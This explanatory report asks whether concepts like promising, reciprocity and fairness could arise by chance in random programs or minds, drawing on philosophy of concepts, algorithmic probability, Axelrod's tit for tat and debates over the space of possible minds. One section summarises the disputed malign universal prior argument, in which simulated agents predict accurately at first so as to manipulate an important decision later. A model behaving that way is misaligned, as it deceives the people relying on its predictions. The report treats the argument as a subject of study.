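# Could human-like social concepts arise by chance in random programs or minds?

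## What the question asks

Social concepts, such as reciprocity, ownership, promise, fairness and another's belief, apply to relations among agents. People acquire them by growing up among other people. This report asks whether such concepts could also arise by chance in a program or mind that nobody designed or taught to have them. The question draws on probability theory, computer science, biology and the philosophy of concepts. The answer depends on what counts as having a social concept, which probability distribution the program or mind is drawn from, and whether anything rewards partial success.

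### A random program and a promise

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out step by step. Suppose someone makes one by picking a thousand symbols, each with equal chance, from the alphabet of a programming language. The program happens to run, and it shares a simulated world with other programs that exchange signals and tokens. An observer notices that whenever the program sends signal Z to a neighbour, it gives that neighbour a token ten steps later. Does the program have the concept of a promise?

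A suggestive name inside the program doesn't show that the program has the concept. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about researchers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. The essay *Truly Part of You* applies the same test to a program that files "happiness" under "state of mind" and holds nothing else about either. If the observer finds a routine named PROMISE, they should therefore rename it and see whether what it does still looks like promising.

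The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that a promise creates an unusual kind of obligation. The promisor takes it on voluntarily, owes it only to the person who received the promise, and seems to create it just by willing it. The promisee can usually release the promisor and, on some accounts, can refuse the promise in the first place. Delivering a token after a signal is not enough to show that a program makes promises, since a vending machine also delivers something after a signal. The observer would want to know whether the program still hands over the token after the neighbour has waived the obligation, and whether it treats signal Z differently from a forecast or a threat.

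The answer also depends on what a concept is. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, defines it as a mental representation that refers to things in the world and that a thinker can recombine with others in thought. Many theorists make recombination a strict requirement, called the generality constraint. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji, and the same holds for any other pair they have concepts of. By that standard, to have the concept of a promise, the program would have to be able to represent a promise from one neighbour to another as well as its own promises. Researchers who study animal behaviour often require less, for example that an animal's responses generalise across a whole category.

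Shea separates a concept from the information that a thinker stores with it. A patient who believes that arthritis can occur in the muscles is wrong about arthritis, but still has a concept of it. Similarly, a random program might have strange beliefs about promises and still have the concept of a promise, but if its beliefs were strange enough, the concept would no longer count as human-like.

If concepts are representations, one also needs to know when an internal state represents something, and fields use the term differently. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews neuroscience, computer science and philosophy and distinguishes four aspects of representation. A state may carry information about something, meaning that the state statistically depends on that thing. The information may be useful for the system's goals. It may be in a format that other parts of the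 system can use. And the system may actually use it, so that the state causally affects what happens downstream. A state can have some of these without the others. On the most permissive usage, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. The random program might log every signal and token, so that an observer could work out who had kept which promises, even if no other part of the program ever read the log. The paper does not rank these usages, since each serves a different kind of research, but an unread log seems insufficient for having a concept.

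*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) requires a representational state to carry information, to be used, and to be capable of misrepresenting. The program should be able to mistake a broken promise for a kept one and act on the error. Without some standard for what the state is supposed to track, an observer could record that the program responded differently at different times, but not that either response was a mistake. Some philosophers also hold that the state must get its role from a history of evolution or learning.

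### Four rungs

Even with a standard for representation in hand, words such as "reciprocity" and "promise" cover a wide range of abilities. It helps to separate four rungs, in rising order of what they demand:

1. responding differently to what another agent did;
2. recognising individuals and their past conduct;
3. representing what another agent believes or wants;
4. holding a norm that binds others too.

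The standard example of rung 1 comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can base their moves on earlier ones. Axelrod (2000) gives tit for tat as an example of a reciprocating strategy. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. A program needs only one bit of memory to do this. It doesn't need to represent a debt, or even represent the other player as an agent.

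One bit of memory is no longer enough when a program has several partners. If it met them in turn and remembered only the last move, it would punish one player for what another had done. A program on rung 2 tells its partners apart and keeps a separate record for each. Promises require at least this much, because a promise is made to a particular partner. Ownership does too, if it means more than holding on to whatever is within reach.

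On rung 3, the program represents something it cannot observe directly. A clear sign of this would be expecting a neighbour to look for a token where the neighbour last saw it, even though someone had since moved it. Promising may require much more. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full, for when a promise-like act creates an obligation. A must deliberately lead B to expect that A will do X. A must know that B wants to be assured of this, must act to assure B, and must have good reason to think that the assurance has succeeded. B must know that A has these intentions and beliefs, and A must intend B to know this and know that B does. Finally, B must know that A has this knowledge and intent, which means B knows that A knows that B knows what A intends.

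An agent can be skilled at reading minds and still treat others as objects. *How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) illustrates the difference with two colleagues at a conference. One can point the other towards the registration desk, and the other can take the hint. Picking her colleague up and putting her down there would be acting on her rather than interacting with her. Interaction in this sense requires a joint plan that is common knowledge: each party subscribes to it, knows that the other does, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

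Rung 4 adds the idea that someone is required to do something. The program applies a rule to its own conduct and to that of others, including conduct that does it no harm. If one neighbour breaks a promise to another, the program registers a violation and perhaps responds, although it has lost no token. According to John Rawls, the rule for promising is roughly that whoever says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless certain excuses apply. He held that rules of this kind create the acts they govern, so a promise would exist only within a practice of promising, just as a home run exists only within baseball.

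David Hume had already taken a similar view that bears directly on the gap between rungs 3 and 4. He wrote that a man unacquainted with society could never make an engagement with another, even if the two could perceive each other's thoughts by intuition. If he was right, perfect access to other minds would not yield the concept of a promise. Others disagree. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasts the view that promising is a rule-governed social practice with the view that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. Scanlon's own principle does not rely on a convention, but it concludes that A *must* do X. A mind that understood all the principle's conditions about knowledge and intention but had no notion of "must" would miss its point.

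The rungs are ordered for convenience, and a higher rung need not include the ones below it. A program that fined every rule-breaker it met might not represent anyone's beliefs. The same word can also apply to several rungs. Reciprocity on rung 1 is tit for tat, while on rung 4 it is the idea that people owe a return for what they receive. Similarly, an equal split of tokens may come from a simple dividing routine or from a judgement that taking more would be unfair. Anyone who claims that a random program contains "reciprocity" or "fairness" therefore needs to specify the rung.

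### Understanding a norm and caring about it

A mind may understand fairness without caring about it. Swindlers understand promising well, since their income depends on victims who trust their false promises. Thomas Hobbes thought the problem was general. In his account, people can make covenants by an act of will, but "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain ambition and greed unless some power makes them afraid to break their word. On this view, people who break covenants understand what a covenant is but lack a motive to keep it.

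Some social reasoning is also the same whatever an agent wants. When two agents try to predict each other, each prediction depends on the other, so they risk an infinite regress. Chater notes that this problem arises whether their interests are selfish, helpful to others or wholly altruistic.

In practice, understanding a concept and being motivated by it are less cleanly separated. Shea counts feelings and evaluations among the things people store with a concept, so two thinkers may share a concept but feel differently about what falls under it. If promises exist only within a practice, enough people must be willing to keep them for the practice to survive, though any one member can understand it without being willing to keep promises. The random program's conduct is therefore ambiguous evidence. If it never hands over the token, it may lack the concept of a promise, or it may have the concept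 but no reason to comply.

### What "by chance" means

A claim about what a random program is likely to contain is meaningful only with a measure, the rule that assigns probabilities to programs, minds or network weights. For any program, however elaborate, some distribution produces it every time. Four measures matter most for this question.

The simplest rule gives every string an equal chance. It needs a fixed alphabet and a limit on length, because no rule can give the same positive probability to infinitely many strings. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, use the example of a string of one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips produce that string with probability 2<sup>-100</sup>, or about 10<sup>-30</sup>, the same as for any jumbled string of ones and zeros of that length.

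One can instead feed the coin flips to a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. The hundred 1s are now a much more likely output than a typical jumble, because a short program can print them. MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability* defines the algorithmic probability of an output as the chance that a stream of random bits begins with a program that makes the machine produce it. The random bits are now instructions that may or may not build the program the observer examines, whereas under equal chance they are that program.

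The description length of a thing, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it on a given universal computer. The shorter the description length, the higher the algorithmic probability. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string that can be described as "32 repetitions of '01'", whereas a patternless string has no description much shorter than itself. Switching to a different universal computer changes the description length by at most a constant that is the same for every string. But that constant depends on the two machines, and someone could build a machine that prints a complete mind in response to a single bit. In general, description length and algorithmic probability can only be approximated, not calculated exactly.

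A third measure applies to neural networks, which are mathematical functions that pass numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight. Someone chooses a layout for the network and then draws the weights at random, often from a bell curve. Many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour, so the probability of a behaviour depends on how much of the space of weights produces it. It also depends on the chosen layout.

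The fourth measure is the proportion of runs of a process, such as evolution or training, that would end in a particular kind of program or mind. Chance enters through mutations, starting weights or the order of examples. The measure also depends on everything in the environment that affects which candidates survive or which changes the training makes. Whether a product of such a process arose "by chance" depends partly on how the phrase is defined, but its probability can differ enormously from the probability of drawing the same thing in a single step.

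A mind with human-like social concepts can exist in the space of possible minds, the set of all mind designs that could exist, without a random draw being likely to produce one. Humans show that such minds exist. Algorithmic probability gives every computable object, including any mind a computer could run, a probability above zero, but that probability could be one in ten or far too small to matter in the lifetime of the universe. The string of one hundred 1s exists in the same space under both coin-flip procedures, but the chance of finding it differs because the measure differs.

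### Three ways to search

The chance of finding a social concept also depends on the search method, as well as on the probability per draw. A blind search draws candidates independently, tests each one, and ignores how close earlier candidates came. It would discard a program that did everything promising requires except let the promisee waive the token, just as it would discard a meaningless one. The universal search that Hutter describes is similar but more orderly. It runs all programs side by side, gives shorter ones a larger share of the time, and discards any whose output fails the check.

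Cumulative selection, such as natural selection, keeps partial successes, makes varied copies of them and tests again. For it to produce a concept on rung 4, some intermediate steps, such as remembering who did what, would have to be advantageous themselves or arise as by-products of something that was.

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. It repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the network's error, which measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. It calculates that direction from the current weights and the training examples, whereas selection has to try out variants. Both methods rely on near misses having something in common with successes. The blog post *counting arguments and ai* objects that a bare count of possibilities ignores this kind of structure.

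## Calculating the chance that a random program contains a given structure

A blind search is only worth running if a single draw has a reasonable chance of success. One version of that chance is the probability that a random string exactly matches a chosen target. If all D symbols in the alphabet are equally likely, each symbol of the string has a 1/D chance of matching the corresponding symbol of the target, so the chance that all L symbols match is D<sup>-L</sup>. For a program of a thousand symbols and an alphabet of 26 letters, that is about 10<sup>-1415</sup>.

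This figure is the chance of drawing one exact program. An observer looking for promises would accept any program that made them, so the figure does not rule out a random program containing a social concept.

### Any string that works

Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, illustrate the difference with the word "origins". They study how life could have begun, so they want to know how likely it is that a random sequence can copy itself. As a toy case, they imagine that a string of letters can copy itself if and only if it contains "origins". There are 26<sup>7</sup>, or about 8 billion, strings of seven letters, and only one of them is the word. In a string of 1,000 letters, the word can begin at any of 994 places and the other 993 letters can be anything, so about one such string in 8 million contains it. A long string is therefore more likely to contain the word than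 a short one, although any particular long string is far less likely to come up.

The general formula counts every string that works. Suppose there are N possible strings of a given length and N<sub>e</sub> of them perform some function in an environment e. Before anyone knows anything about a string, the uncertainty about which one it is equals log N. Learning that it performs the function reduces the uncertainty to log N<sub>e</sub>. The difference is the functional information:

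I = log<sub>D</sub> N − log<sub>D</sub> N<sub>e</sub> = −log<sub>D</sub>(N<sub>e</sub>/N)

Because the logarithms have base D, the unit is one symbol's worth of information. For a 26-letter alphabet, that is about 4.7 bits. A random draw succeeds with probability N<sub>e</sub>/N, so

P = D<sup>-I</sup>

This calculation is similar to the first, with the functional information I in place of the length L. For the word "origins", I is 7 in seven-letter strings but about 4.9 in strings of 1,000 letters, because the word can start at many positions in the longer strings.

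Length now matters only if it changes I. A longer string has more places for the working part, which lowers I. But Adami and LaBar point out that it also has more room for something that ruins the function, which raises I. If a single instruction anywhere in a program would stop it from copying itself, the absence of that instruction counts as part of the functional information. Similarly, a random program might contain a complete routine for promising but never run it, because an earlier instruction halts the program.

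The formula P = D<sup>-I</sup> restates the fraction of strings that work, so it can't be used to find that fraction. With "origins", anyone can count the strings, but nobody can list the programs that make promises, and that list would get shorter with each test the observer added. If only half of the programs that deliver tokens on signal Z also stop when the neighbour waives the obligation, testing for that adds one bit of functional information. If one in a thousand does, it adds about ten. The four rungs therefore correspond to different amounts of functional information, even for a single word such as "reciprocity".

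The chance also depends on the measure. Adami and LaBar drew a billion seven-letter strings with every letter equally likely and never got "origins". When they drew another billion with each letter as frequent as it is in English, they got the word twice. Their formula predicts about 1.5 successes per billion strings for the second method and one per 8 billion for the first. The bias helps because the letters of "origins" are fairly common in English. If g were never drawn, the word could never appear, however closely the frequencies of the other letters matched English.

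This kind of bias still leaves long targets very unlikely. If all letters are equally likely, the chance of producing the first 30 characters of Hamlet's soliloquy is about one in 3 × 10<sup>42</sup>. Using English letter frequencies improves that by a factor of only about 46,700. A search that received feedback after each attempt on which letters were right would do far better, but it would no longer be blind.

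### When a short program does the writing

Algorithmic probability, in which the coin flips supply a program for a universal computer, is a more drastic change of measure. A program p that is |p| bits long has a chance of 2<sup>-|p|</sup> of being what the coin flips spell out. Several programs may print the same output x, so the algorithmic probability of x is the sum over all of them:

m(x) = Σ 2<sup>-|p|</sup>, for every program p that prints x and halts

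Kirchherr, Li and Vitányi (1997) explain in *The Miraculous Universal Distribution* that no valid program may be the beginning of another if this is to be a sensible probability. Otherwise, the probabilities could add up to more than one. A language meets this condition if every program ends with the word "stop" and uses that word nowhere else.

The largest term in the sum comes from the shortest program that produces x. This program's length is the description length K(x), so it contributes 2<sup>-K(x)</sup>. Hutter and colleagues cite a theorem by Leonid Levin showing that, even with all the longer programs included, m(x) equals 2<sup>-K(x)</sup> up to a constant factor that is the same for every x. The probability of x is therefore approximately that of its shortest program.

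Kirchherr and colleagues connect this with an observation by Pierre-Simon Laplace. If letters on a table spell "Constantinople", people don't attribute it to chance. Laplace argued that this arrangement is no less possible than any other, but that it is far more likely to have been made by someone who knew the word than by chance. Coin flips produce a given string of n bits with probability 2<sup>-n</sup>. If a cause that takes m bits to describe would produce the string, the chance of getting that cause is at least 2<sup>-m</sup>. The string is then about 2<sup>n−m</sup> times more likely to come from the cause than from coin flips.

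The chance that a random program prints something capable of promising is the sum of m(x) over all such outputs x. Any program p that prints one of them gives a lower bound of 2<sup>-|p|</sup> on this sum. Finding an upper bound is much harder. No general method can determine which programs eventually halt, so, as Hutter and colleagues explain, m(x) can only be approximated from below. Finding a shorter program that prints x raises the estimate, and in general nobody can be sure that no shorter one exists. It is therefore easier to show that a concept has at least a certain probability under this measure than to show that it is extremely unlikely.

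All of these figures depend on the language. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* traces the basic theory to a report that Solomonoff published in November 1960, and credits him with the invariance theorem, which limits how much the choice of language can matter. The limit exists because programs in one language can be translated into another. In Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, putting a fixed string called the compiler in front of any program for a given machine lets a universal machine run it. If the compiler is c bits long, changing languages adds at most c bits to any description length and lowers any probability by a factor of at most 2<sup>c</sup>.

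This constant hardly matters when comparing two descriptions whose lengths differ by millions of bits, but for a single concept it may matter more than anything else. Suppose the shortest program for promising takes 5,000 bits in an ordinary language. Someone then designs a second language in which the 3-bit program 101 means "make and keep promises", and builds everything this requires into the computer. Three coin flips now have a 1/8 chance of producing that program. A compiler that translates the second language into the first must spell out what 101 does, so the compiler, and therefore the constant, must be at least 4,997 bits long. A claim that promises are likely in random programs is therefore worth little unless whoever chose the language wasn't thinking of promises.

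### Tit for tat in bits

Tit for tat is simple enough for an exact count. *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, part of a software library's documentation, sets out a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

*The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1987) describes a tournament for which Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for tat was the simplest of the 14 entries and had the highest average score. It also won a second tournament, which attracted 62 entries from six countries.

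Every strategy that remembers only the previous round and always makes the same choice in the same situation needs an opening move and a response to each of that round's four possible outcomes. Tit for tat fills in these five entries as follows.

| What happened in the previous round | Tit for tat's move |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (opening move) | Cooperate |
| Both cooperated | Cooperate |
| It cooperated and the other defected | Defect |
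| It defected and the other cooperated | Cooperate |
| Both defected | Defect |

Each entry is a choice between two moves, so it takes one bit. Five bits allow 32 strategies, and exactly one of them is tit for tat. Filling in the table by tossing a coin five times would therefore produce tit for tat with probability 1/32.

Axelrod used a richer coding, with three rounds of memory, in an experiment that evolved strategies by selection. Three rounds with four possible outcomes each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 histories, so the table has 64 one-bit entries. Because a game starts with no history, six more bits encode an imaginary move by each player in each of the three rounds before it. The full string has 70 bits, so there are 2<sup>70</sup>, or about 10<sup>21</sup>, possible strings.

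A string encodes tit for tat exactly in this coding only if all 64 entries copy the other player's latest move and the imaginary history ends with the other player cooperating, which makes the opening move right. The other five bits of the imaginary history make no difference. The exact rule fixes 65 bits, so a random string contains it with probability 2<sup>-65</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>-20</sup>, compared with 1/32 in the first coding.

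Much of that gap comes from the same mistake as D<sup>-L</sup>, counting one way of writing something instead of everything that behaves the same way. Axelrod mentions in a note that some strings amount to the same strategy because they include instructions for histories that can never arise. Tit for tat has many such instructions because it always copies the other player's previous move. Once the game is under way, the other player's moves in the last three rounds and tit for tat's own move in the first of those rounds determine the whole three-round history. Each of these four moves has two options, so only 16 of the 64 histories can occur.

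The other 48 entries can mostly hold anything. Fixing the 16 that matter takes 16 bits. The first few moves depend on the imaginary history, and getting them right takes about two more bits. So roughly one random string in 300,000 (2<sup>-18</sup>) plays exactly like tit for tat against every opponent. At a hundred draws a second, a blind search would find such a string in less than an hour on average, compared with about 12 billion years for the exact table.

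Which of these two figures is right depends on whether players can make mistakes. If a player who means to cooperate sometimes defects by accident, the game can produce histories that cannot arise in error-free play. Most of the strings that matched tit for tat without errors respond differently from it to some of these histories. If the observer wants a strategy that reciprocates even after its own mistakes, all 64 entries matter again and the probability falls back to 2<sup>-65</sup>. An observer who watched only error-free games could not tell which strings would still match tit for tat after a mistake.

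A longer memory makes reciprocity rarer because Axelrod's coding has no way to express "ignore everything except the last move", so random bits must match the rule separately in every entry. Remembering a fourth round would raise the number of entries to 256 and make the exact rule vastly less likely, although the rule would be no more complicated.

Algorithmic probability doesn't have this problem. If one lists the 64 histories so that the other player's latest move alternates from one entry to the next, tit for tat's table is "cooperate, defect" repeated 32 times, the same pattern as Hutter's "32 repetitions of '01'". Extending the table to a fourth round of memory only requires changing 32 to 128 in the program that prints it.

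The same difference affects the step from rung 1 to rung 2. Suppose a strategy has ten partners and a separate five-bit table for each. The chance that random bits produce tit for tat towards all ten is 2<sup>-50</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. A program could instead store the five-bit rule once, keep a record for each partner and apply the rule to whichever partner it meets. It would need only five bits for the rule, plus the bits for record-keeping. With a hundred partners, the separate tables would take 500 bits, but the program with the shared rule would be hardly any longer than it was with ten.

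### Writing a concept out

Promising, unlike tit for tat, cannot be written as a short table of situations and responses. To produce it directly, random bits would have to encode whatever mechanism represents promisers, promisees and obligations. Nobody knows how many bits this would take.

For scale, Adami and LaBar estimate that human DNA holds about half a billion bits of functional information, assuming that natural selection preserves the function of about 8% of it. They regard this as an upper limit because protein-coding DNA contains a good deal of variation and redundancy. But protein-coding DNA makes up only about 1% of the genome, so they expect that the true figure isn't much lower. The chance of getting half a billion specified bits at random is about 10<sup>-150,000,000</sup>.

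However, this figure is for a whole organism. An animal that never made a promise would still need most of those bits to build its lungs, blood and defences against infection, so the estimate may be far too high for a single concept. It also leaves out what people learn from others. DNA builds a brain that can learn to promise, but a child who grew up without any company would have the same half a billion bits and, if Hume was right, no idea of a promise. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for the concept. It is also not the chance that humans would evolve, because, as Adami and LaBar stress, almost all of the information in the genome comes from evolution and not from blind drawing.

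### Growing a concept inside a simulated world

The coin flips could also produce a short program that simulates a whole world. If creatures evolved there and formed societies, they might start making promises even if the program contained no description of promising.

A roundabout program can be the shortest. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, imagines a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program. The shortest way to write almost anything in the new language is therefore to type exec with each letter repeated ten times, followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. Xu suggests that simulating a universe could shorten a program in a similar way. His example is a program that predicts what a person will type next. It could simulate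 the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, or the universe from the beginning of time. Simulating the universe takes by far the most computation but may require the shortest program, since the universe probably had a simpler starting state than the Earth.

Yudkowsky makes the same point about description length in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He suggests that a program for the entire universe might need only about 500 bits, or whatever it takes to write down the true laws of physics. That program would produce every human genome as it ran, although a single genome holds about a million times as many bits. He also describes a program that runs artificial evolution with 10<sup>44</sup> organisms and prints the winner. However intricate the winner looks, its shortest description is no longer than the program that defines the tournament and the rule for winning.

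Evolution needs mutations, so the program needs a source of variation. If each mutation came from a real coin flip, a description of that particular history would have to include every flip, which would make the history extremely improbable. Schmidhuber describes worlds whose apparent noise comes from a pseudo-random generator, a short routine whose output looks patternless. The whole history of such a world still has a short description.

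Xu estimates the probability of a world of this kind using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. People who compete to write the shortest programs have written its rules in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the 6-byte version, adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square, and allows 2 bytes for a rule that reads something out of the grid. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>-39</sup>. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range, which corresponds to probabilities from about 10<sup>-24</sup> to about 10<sup>-2408</sup>.

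Much of this estimate is guesswork. Replacing the 6-byte version of the rules with the 96-byte version divides the probability by about 10<sup>217</sup>, which shows how large the language constant can be in practice. Xu chooses the smallest number because, in his argument, the creatures can concentrate on languages that happen to favour their world. That reason doesn't apply to someone who only wants to know what random programs contain, so they must choose a language first.

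The starting pattern is even less certain. Xu bases his guess on patterns in the Game of Life that grow forever from only 10 cells, and on a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a related game called HighLife. Growing and copying are far from intelligent life, let alone fairness. Xu says he is not an expert on this.

### The cost of pointing

A program that runs a world computes everything in it and may also print it. If the question is whether a promise occurs anywhere in the computation, the program doesn't need to do anything more. If the output has to be only a mind that makes promises, for example one that could join the other programs in the observer's simulation, the program must also pick that mind out of its world.

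Locating a structure within a world can take more bits than describing the whole world. Yudkowsky compares this to the difference between giving directions to a city and giving directions to one grain of sand on one of its beaches. The Earth alone has a much greater description length than the universe that contains it, because a program for the Earth has to locate it within the universe. He argues that if the universe includes every branch that quantum mechanics allows, locating this particular Earth takes about as many bits as listing the positions of its atoms.

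But Yudkowsky's case concerns one particular planet, and here any mind with the concept would do. The formula for functional information applies again, with places in the simulated world instead of strings. If one place in a million holds a suitable mind, a random address finds one with probability 10<sup>-6</sup>, so specifying such a place takes about 20 bits. If only one place in 10<sup>50</sup> does, it takes about 166 bits, which is still small compared with the 5,000 bits in the invented example of direct writing. Xu expects agents with goals to gain control of more and more of their universe as it runs, which would make them easier to find at random. A rule can also specify the location, as "print the winner" does in Yudkowsky's tournament. The rule "print a creature that understands promises" would be less helpful, because it has to include a test for understanding promises, which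 might be as long as the concept.

The indirect route is therefore more likely whenever the world and the pointer together take fewer bits than the concept. This condition fails for tit for tat, because no world is shorter than five bits. It may well hold for a concept on rung 4, but nobody has measured either quantity.

### How the argument about the universal prior bears on this

Xu was developing an argument by Paul Christiano about what would happen if someone used algorithmic probability to make predictions, not estimating the chance of social concepts. Algorithmic probability used this way is called the universal prior or the Solomonoff prior. A prior is the set of probabilities one starts with before seeing any evidence. The predictor would consider all programs that match the data so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. Some of these programs would simulate worlds with intelligent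 inhabitants. Those inhabitants might work out that their world influences someone else's predictions, and then predict accurately for a while so they could manipulate an important decision later.

The later steps of this argument are disputed. The essay *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that nobody can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program could not use it or simulate anyone who did. It is therefore unclear how they would search for universes to influence. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* takes the argument more seriously but still raises many reservations about whether it works.

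The chance of social concepts depends only on the first step, the claim that a short program can run a world in which life and then a civilisation evolve. This is plausible because the physics of our own world seems to have a short description and evolution is a simple process that could occur in many worlds. But we can't tell from one known example what share of short programs do the same. Moreover, Christiano's argument requires only agents that pursue goals, and a world could be full of such agents without any of them having a concept of fairness.

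### Charging for time

Algorithmic probability ignores how long a program runs, and the indirect route relies on this. A 128-bit program that takes longer than the age of the universe to produce its first society counts as much as one that finishes in a second. The physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure that takes running time into account, called logical depth. A thing is logically deep if every program close in length to the shortest one takes a very long time to produce it. A string of one hundred 1s is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A patternless string is also shallow, because its shortest program just copies it out. A society that evolved over billions of simulated years would probably be deep, because it has a short description but no known fast way to compute the society from that description.

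Schmidhuber proposes a measure called the speed prior, which penalizes computation time directly and is based on a version of the universal search that Hutter describes. Everything this search cannot produce within a time t has a total probability inversely proportional to t. If a society took at least 10<sup>30</sup> steps to evolve, for instance, all the worlds that contained one would together have a probability of about 10<sup>-30</sup>, a penalty of about 100 bits, however short their programs were. That penalty alone would not make the indirect route less likely than writing out thousands of bits directly. But no blind search that someone could actually run would find a simulated society, because it would have to run a program for those 10<sup>30</sup> steps before it could check whether the program had worked.

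*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* questions whether a speed prior would remove the influence of simulated worlds from predictions. A program can take account of a world without fully simulating it, by reasoning abstractly about what it would contain. The same could hold for promises. A fast program might work out what agents who depend on one another would expect, without simulating them. But the random bits would also have to supply the program's ability to reason about other agents.

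## Arguments from the size of the space of possible minds

Other arguments start from the number of possible kinds of mind, rather than an estimate of how many bits a concept takes. If human minds occupy a tiny part of a vast space of possible minds, it may seem obvious that a mind drawn from that space would have no idea of fairness or promising. Most writers who use this picture are trying to work out what future AI systems will want, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to social concepts.

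### The map of possible minds

The computer scientist Aaron Sloman described the range of possible minds in his 1984 paper "The structure of the space of possible minds". Philip Ball quotes it at length in *The Book of Minds* (2022). Sloman started from the ordinary differences between adults and infants, between humans and chimpanzees or mice, and between all of these and machines. He wanted people to give up the idea of a single major boundary between things with minds and things without. He thought the space has many discontinuities, so it is neither a continuum nor a dichotomy. He proposed to map it by classifying what different systems can and can't do, then explaining what enables them to do it.

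A map like this would list recognising a partner, tracking another's belief and holding a norm separately, and a system could have one without the others. Shanahan makes a similar point about consciousness in *The Space of Possible Minds*. He can imagine an AI that is aware of its surroundings but feels no emotion and cannot suffer.

Sloman (2010), in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, adds that researchers should study both the designs of minds and the requirements those minds have to meet. He expects the space of artificial designs to be larger than the space of biological ones because artificial designs face fewer constraints. Requirements matter for social concepts because, if a design has to cope with other agents, social abilities might be common among the designs that succeed, even if they are very rare in the space as a whole.

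Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, drew all humans as a tiny dot on a map of minds, and considered only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. A claim that every such mind has some property has 2<sup>trillion</sup> chances to be false, a number with about 300 billion digits, and a claim that at least one has it has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky advised against saying that all minds do something or that none do. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* repeats the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, and adds that people can still think about properties that most minds might have.

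The space of possible minds is infinite if programs can be any length. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as programs, so each one corresponds to a whole number. He imagines a mind whose favourite number is N, copies it, and changes the copy's favourite number to N + 1. If knowing one different fact is enough to make a different mind, repeating this step produces infinitely many minds. The humans who have ever lived, roughly 100 billion, are a finite subset of these possible minds.

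### What size alone can show

People have used this picture to support three claims:

1. minds without human social concepts exist somewhere in the space;
2. nobody should assume that an unknown mind has these concepts;
3. a mind that someone builds or draws at random will probably lack them.

The size of the space of possible minds makes it plausible that some lack our social concepts, but doesn't prove it. A commenter on Arbital compares Yudkowsky's argument to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers, when a theorem rules this out. An example would be better evidence. Someone could write a program that learns and plans in a simulated world with no other agents, and leave out everything to do with other agents. This would show that a mind can lack our social concepts, unless the definition of a mind already requires social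 abilities. Yampolskiy, for instance, considers only minds that can interact with their environment and with other minds. Any mind that does so is already close to rung 1, responding differently depending on what another agent did.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have complex motivations, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

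In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong narrows the thesis to a claim about what can exist. He imagines an agent with unlimited resources that wants some goal G and tries to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some G this designer must fail, and that a highly motivated human society would also fail if it had a million years to try. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the space of possible minds.

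The orthogonality thesis leaves open what these agents understand. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If people kept interfering with the count, the AI might need to understand promises and property well.

We shouldn't assume that an unknown mind has our concepts, because some minds lack them and we don't know whether this is one of those minds. People need this advice because, as Bostrom explains, we judge minds by the range of existing humans. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill therefore seem very different to us, although their brains were nearly identical. Someone who finds fairness obvious may similarly overestimate how many other minds would find it obvious.

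But assuming that the unknown mind lacks the concept would be just as wrong. The advice also matters less once the observer learns where the mind came from. For example, Bostrom thinks that an intelligent alien from a social species might resent free-riders and perhaps care about its reputation, and that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motives.

The claim that a mind will *probably* lack social concepts requires a measure over possible minds. Yampolskiy's favourite-number argument can start from a mind that understands promises or from one that doesn't, and either way it yields infinitely many minds of the same kind. One could list the two kinds alternately, so that about half the minds in any long stretch of the list understood promises, or list a thousand of one kind for each one of the other. The proportion depends on the order of the list, and nothing about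 the minds determines that order.

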